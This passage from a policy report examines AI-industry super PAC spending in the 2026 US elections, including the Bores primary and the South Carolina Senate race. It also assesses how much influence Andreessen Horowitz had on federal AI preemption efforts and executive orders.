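Leading the Future spent more on the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district than on any other race. It opposed Alex Bores, the state Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act. Think Big spent about $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the network's spending on federal candidates in the cycle.

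Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules, came to his defence. It launched a few months after Leading the Future and has the same structure, with one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and a 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action. Two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Critics of the network say Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business.

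Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. But the group gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The transfer does not show that Anthropic's money paid for the Bores advertisements, because Public First Action can have other donors it does not name.

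Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026). Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat.

Leading the Future beat its chosen opponent, Bores, despite being heavily outspent, but it gained little on policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The attack may still have been worthwhile for Leading the Future if it deterred other legislators from writing similar bills, though the vote in one district cannot show whether it did.

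### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks largely avoided close races. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

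Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. This dislike probably had some effect, since voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. But Fairshake's strategy already included supporting likely winners, so choosing safe seats is not by itself evidence of a retreat. Some choices are hard to explain as lobbying for light regulation, such as the $200,000 that Hashim and Irwin found was spent in support of Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

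The network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race. Senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, and Trump backed his sister, Darline Graham, who won the Republican nomination to replace him (OPB, *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother*, 2026). She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

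Published totals for the network's spending on Graham run from $2.3 million to $5.2 million, but most of the differences can be explained:

- PaidForPolitics counts $2.3 million, all of it from American Mission.
- Stan gives $4.8 million from two super PACs. Building the Future spent about $2.5 million in total, so the figures match if all of that went to Graham.
- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million. She published it the morning after the election, probably before the last spending reports had arrived.
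- Citation Needed's network page gives $5.2 million. A separate Citation Needed page lists $374,286 that American Mission spent supporting Lindsey Graham, and the higher total may include it.

The best figure for Darline Graham alone is therefore about $4.8 million.

Fairshake made a much larger effort in Ohio but failed to stop Sherrod Brown, who was running again. Crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican senator Jon Husted and another $24 million against Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). In Wisconsin, Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite nearly $2 million in crypto support. Fairshake's main success in a close general-election race was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn, who lost to the Republican incumbent,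 Senator Pete Ricketts.

Both networks favoured Republicans, in a year when Democrats won heavily. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats. Leading the Future's network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. It also spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, a Democrat, and nothing opposing Republicans.

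Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Citation Needed's tracker shows no cash remaining, which is inconsistent with its own figures for money raised and spent. The network's larger problem may be its donors. Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted contributing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

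### What the success rates can show

Fairshake described its midterm results much more favourably. Its spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%, compared with the 91% it claimed after 2024. White separated the races in which Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite from the competitive ones.

| Measure of Fairshake's 2026 record | Result |
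|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 |
| Races where its candidate was favoured | 74 of 74 |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 of 18 |
| Competitive general-election races | 1 of 4 |
| Share of its $154.5 million spent on the winning side | About half |

White's two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, which differs slightly from Fairshake's count but hardly affects the result. Fairshake's candidate was expected to win anyway in four-fifths of the races. In the competitive races, its candidates won only slightly more than half the time.

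Fairshake did better in primaries. White's figures imply that it won 9 of 14 competitive primaries and runoffs. This fits a common view that outside spending matters more when voters cannot choose by party and may not know the candidates, but 14 races are too few to show whether that view is correct.

Leading the Future also judged its success by whether its candidates won. After the early primaries it claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News, and its spokesman later spoke of building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". PaidForPolitics found that 69% of the general-election money from the network's three older super PACs went to the winning side in races called by mid-November. That figure excludes Building the Future, and if all of that group's $2.5 million went to Darline Graham, the share for the whole network falls to about half.

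Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own record was also weak, since most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. White's broader finding, that the crypto and AI side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, can mislead because it combines groups with opposing aims. One of the three wins, in Colorado, belonged to the groups that want stronger AI rules.

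The losses do not prove that the money was wasted, either. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) shows that only 3% of the $345.1 million that SLF PAC spent in called races went to the winning side, compared with 100% of the $281.5 million from WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart. For Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican arm, the figure was 22%. The national swing to the Democrats explains much of this, and it would have hurt Fairshake's Republican candidates whatever Fairshake spent.

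The effect of the spending is hard to measure because no one knows how each race would have gone without it. A super PAC can record a win after spending $100,000 on a candidate who was already 30 points ahead, or a loss after moving a close race by two points. Opposing spending makes the effect even harder to isolate, as in the Bores primary, where both networks were trying to sway the same voters. Even in Nebraska, Fairshake's best result, Ricketts might have won without the $13.5 million, since he was a sitting Republican senator in a conservative state.

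## How far the firm has shaped federal AI policy

The best evidence that a16z shapes federal AI policy comes from the people it lobbies. In February 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that the firm was "regularly the first outside call" when top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides considered moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. They call Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), a fuller version of the article, also reports that a former White House official said the firm has a veto over virtually all AI proposals. The Revolving Door Project, citing Bloomberg, attributes the veto to McCune himself.

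Bloomberg did not name these officials and aides, who mostly described the firm's access. An aide who calls McCune first may follow his advice, or may only want to know how strongly the industry will object. Birnbaum and Seddiq also report that a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, said only Trump has a veto over policy, and that McCune said Trump alone makes the administration's AI policy. Neither man could easily have said otherwise. The firm's opponents have their own reasons to exaggerate its power. Doug Calidas, who lobbies for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that defends state AI laws, called a16z possibly the most powerful single organisation he had seen in recent years.

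### The firm's people in government

Andreessen's seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology carries little formal power, because the council only advises the president and cannot write rules or bind an agency. His personal contact with Trump, which predates the seat, probably matters more. In December 2024 he said he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping with hiring and policy. According to Birnbaum and Seddiq, he still often talks to Trump by phone about technology and stays in touch with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

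Sriram Krishnan joined a16z as a general partner in 2021 and opened its London office. Trump then appointed him senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. Fortune (2025) reported that he and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto adviser, produced the AI Action Plan that Trump had commissioned on taking office. Krishnan could draft policy and argue for it inside the White House, but he had no power to sign orders or regulate companies, and preemption by statute needed votes in Congress. Krishnan left in June 2026, though Sacks said he would keep advising the White House from outside.

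Scott Kupor, who was a managing partner at a16z for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the federal civil service. He can affect how agencies hire and manage technical staff, but he has no authority over AI developers or state laws. His appointment shows how close the firm is to the administration, but very little about who decides AI policy.

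Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at a16z, held a less prominent post that was closer to the firm's business. He was acting chief AI officer at the health department until he joined OpenAI in March 2026. The firm had lobbied the department, and in December 2025 an office there proposed scrapping a requirement that developers of health software disclose how they built and tested their AI tools. The Revolving Door Project presents the lobbying and the proposal together. The timing is consistent with the firm having influenced the proposal, but the group cites no draft or meeting that connects a16z or Bowman-Davis to it. The administration was cutting regulation everywhere and might well have proposed this change without prompting.

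### Four attempts at preemption

Preemption is a better test of influence than appointments, because the firm has said publicly what it wants from Congress.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Republican governors, pro-Trump influencers and child-safety groups fought it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Birnbaum and Seddiq attribute the proposal to the tech industry's allies in Congress and describe no particular role for a16z.

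*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November 2025. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune was the first person outside government to get a call about the plan. He backed it and went beyond access by helping to coordinate Sacks, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. But Republicans were already considering the idea when they called him, and Congress left it out of the bill.

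On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directs the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A source close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z had helped with the order. The order also reflects a legal argument the firm had promoted, based on the "dormant commerce clause". Under this doctrine, courts have long read Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as a limit on state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or burden it too heavily.

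This is the strongest evidence that a16z influenced the content of a federal AI policy, but it rests on one unnamed source and a resemblance between two arguments.

The order also gave the firm much less than a statute would have. A president can order lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants, but he cannot repeal state laws, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued within days. The closest thing to a result was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Musk's xAI, one of a16z's investments, sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but it had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before the order.

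In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat AI laws like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

**The Obernolte-Trahan draft.** a16z published its own roadmap for a federal law about a week after the executive order. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that key Republicans were using it as their starting point. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but would not affect laws on how the models are used. An explanatory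 document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The firm draws the same line between development and use. The draft would have given it three years of the preemption it wanted, but would also have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's safety rules. Although the revenue threshold would have spared startups, the firm had earlier rejected proposals for significant new duties on AI development, and its roadmap had proposed that developers disclose little more than basic facts about their models.

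Any legislator who wanted national rules for models without eliminating state consumer protection could have drawn the line where Obernolte and Trahan did, so the overlap does not show that the firm drew it for them.

The terms have since moved further from what a16z wanted. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under that approach, California and New York could keep adding requirements for model developers, which the firm has been trying to stop.

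Congress had passed no preemption law by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on any AI legislation. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### Other explanations for what the firm got

Many of the officials a16z lobbied already agreed with it. Vice President JD Vance told an audience in July 2025, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." Such agreement can easily look like influence. For example, Andreessen wanted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI revoked, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office.

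In a July 2024 podcast, the founders described a three-hour dinner with Trump, read out his platform's promise to repeal the order, and said they had confirmed it with him. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. The passages he quotes show only that the founders discussed the promise with Trump. Trump had already promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, so the idea did not come from the dinner.

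However, the officials' views were not entirely independent of the firm. Krishnan came from a16z, and Andreessen helped with hiring during the transition. If Andreessen helped choose officials who then agreed with him, some of the firm's influence came through hiring, before any lobbying. The extent of that influence depends on which of them Trump would have appointed anyway.

Other companies were also pushing for a single federal standard. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism" while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future. Because several companies asked for the same thing, the result can't show which of them influenced it.

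Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers that they were willing to compromise on federal standards, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq, while a16z's refusals to do so sometimes frustrated its larger allies' lobbyists. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, defended the refusals with the firm's usual argument about startups and compliance costs. By making a compromise harder to reach while Republicans controlled Congress, the firm may have unintentionally helped leave the question to Democrats.

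Election spending could also have influenced lawmakers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that such spending affects both who wins and how the winners later vote. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI safety group, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that everyone Gandhi spoke to knew about Leading the Future's planned $100 million. But the super PAC launched after the Senate had removed the moratorium, so it can't explain the moratorium's support in the House. It had its money by the time of the defence bill, and preemption failed again. White found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed candidates who lost in November, so the threat of such spending probably looks weaker now.

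ARI, on the other side of the debate, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and her position later moved towards ARI's. Proving that the advertisements caused this shift would be as hard as proving that a16z's money changed anyone else's vote.

### The administration's actions in 2026

Masnick's June 2026 article on the technology site Techdirt makes the main argument that the firm failed to get its way. The founders had backed Trump partly because, they said, Biden wanted to hold back powerful AI models. Masnick argues that Trump's administration then held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI and pressured Meta, while the founders said nothing. He concludes that they had wanted access more than any particular policy. News reports from the time support most of his facts, though some of the actions were milder than he suggests.

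In May the White House prepared an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release (The Decoder). Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him since the previous evening (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary reviews (Fortune, 2026), so the industry was divided. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day window (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it partly a "rehash" of proposals in the Biden order that Trump had revoked (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026).

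The action against Anthropic was much harsher. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Masnick writes that the government forced the company to turn the models off. That was the effect, though the order didn't require it. DW reported that the department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and fix them.

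Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The limits had ended by 8 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official then denied that the administration had given OpenAI approval, saying the company did not need it. Masnick cites reports that officials were angry at Meta for not letting them review its models before release, which is pressure but not a restriction.

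All this is hard to reconcile with a16z having a veto over federal AI policy. The firm owns part of OpenAI, Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and the firm opposes government control over how companies develop models. The Anthropic order is more ambiguous, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and funds the political network that opposes Leading the Future. a16z could have disliked the precedent and still gained from Anthropic's trouble.

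The former official's remark may also have been more accurate in February than in June. By June, Sacks had left his White House post and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that influence was moving to others, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Mythos's hacking abilities had also made AI a matter of national security, on which a venture capital firm has less to offer than on the cost of state laws. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked on preemption with Sacks and Krishnan, still advocated for it in the White House.

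### Evidence that would separate access from influence

The cancelled signing in May is a useful model for tracing influence, because reporters established who spoke to Trump, when, and how the order changed afterwards. Even so, the cause of the cancellation is uncertain. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Musk denied reports that he had helped talk Trump out of signing and said he still did not know what was in the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. None of these accounts names a16z among the callers.

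For the December 2025 order, comparable evidence would be successive drafts and the firm's comments on them. A passage added or removed after a16z asked for the change would be strong evidence of its influence, especially if officials had earlier wanted something else and no other company had made the same request. Requests can be specific enough to trace. Alex Bores told Birnbaum and Seddiq that when he asked the firm how the RAISE Act should define a small developer, it proposed any company with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products.

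Records of meetings would help establish the order of events, but most are unavailable to the public. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the public cannot use the act to request a president's records until five years after he leaves office. The act does cover the Office of Science and Technology Policy, though the office can withhold some internal discussions. Krishnan's emails with his former colleagues at a16z are therefore among the few relevant White House records that a journalist could request now.
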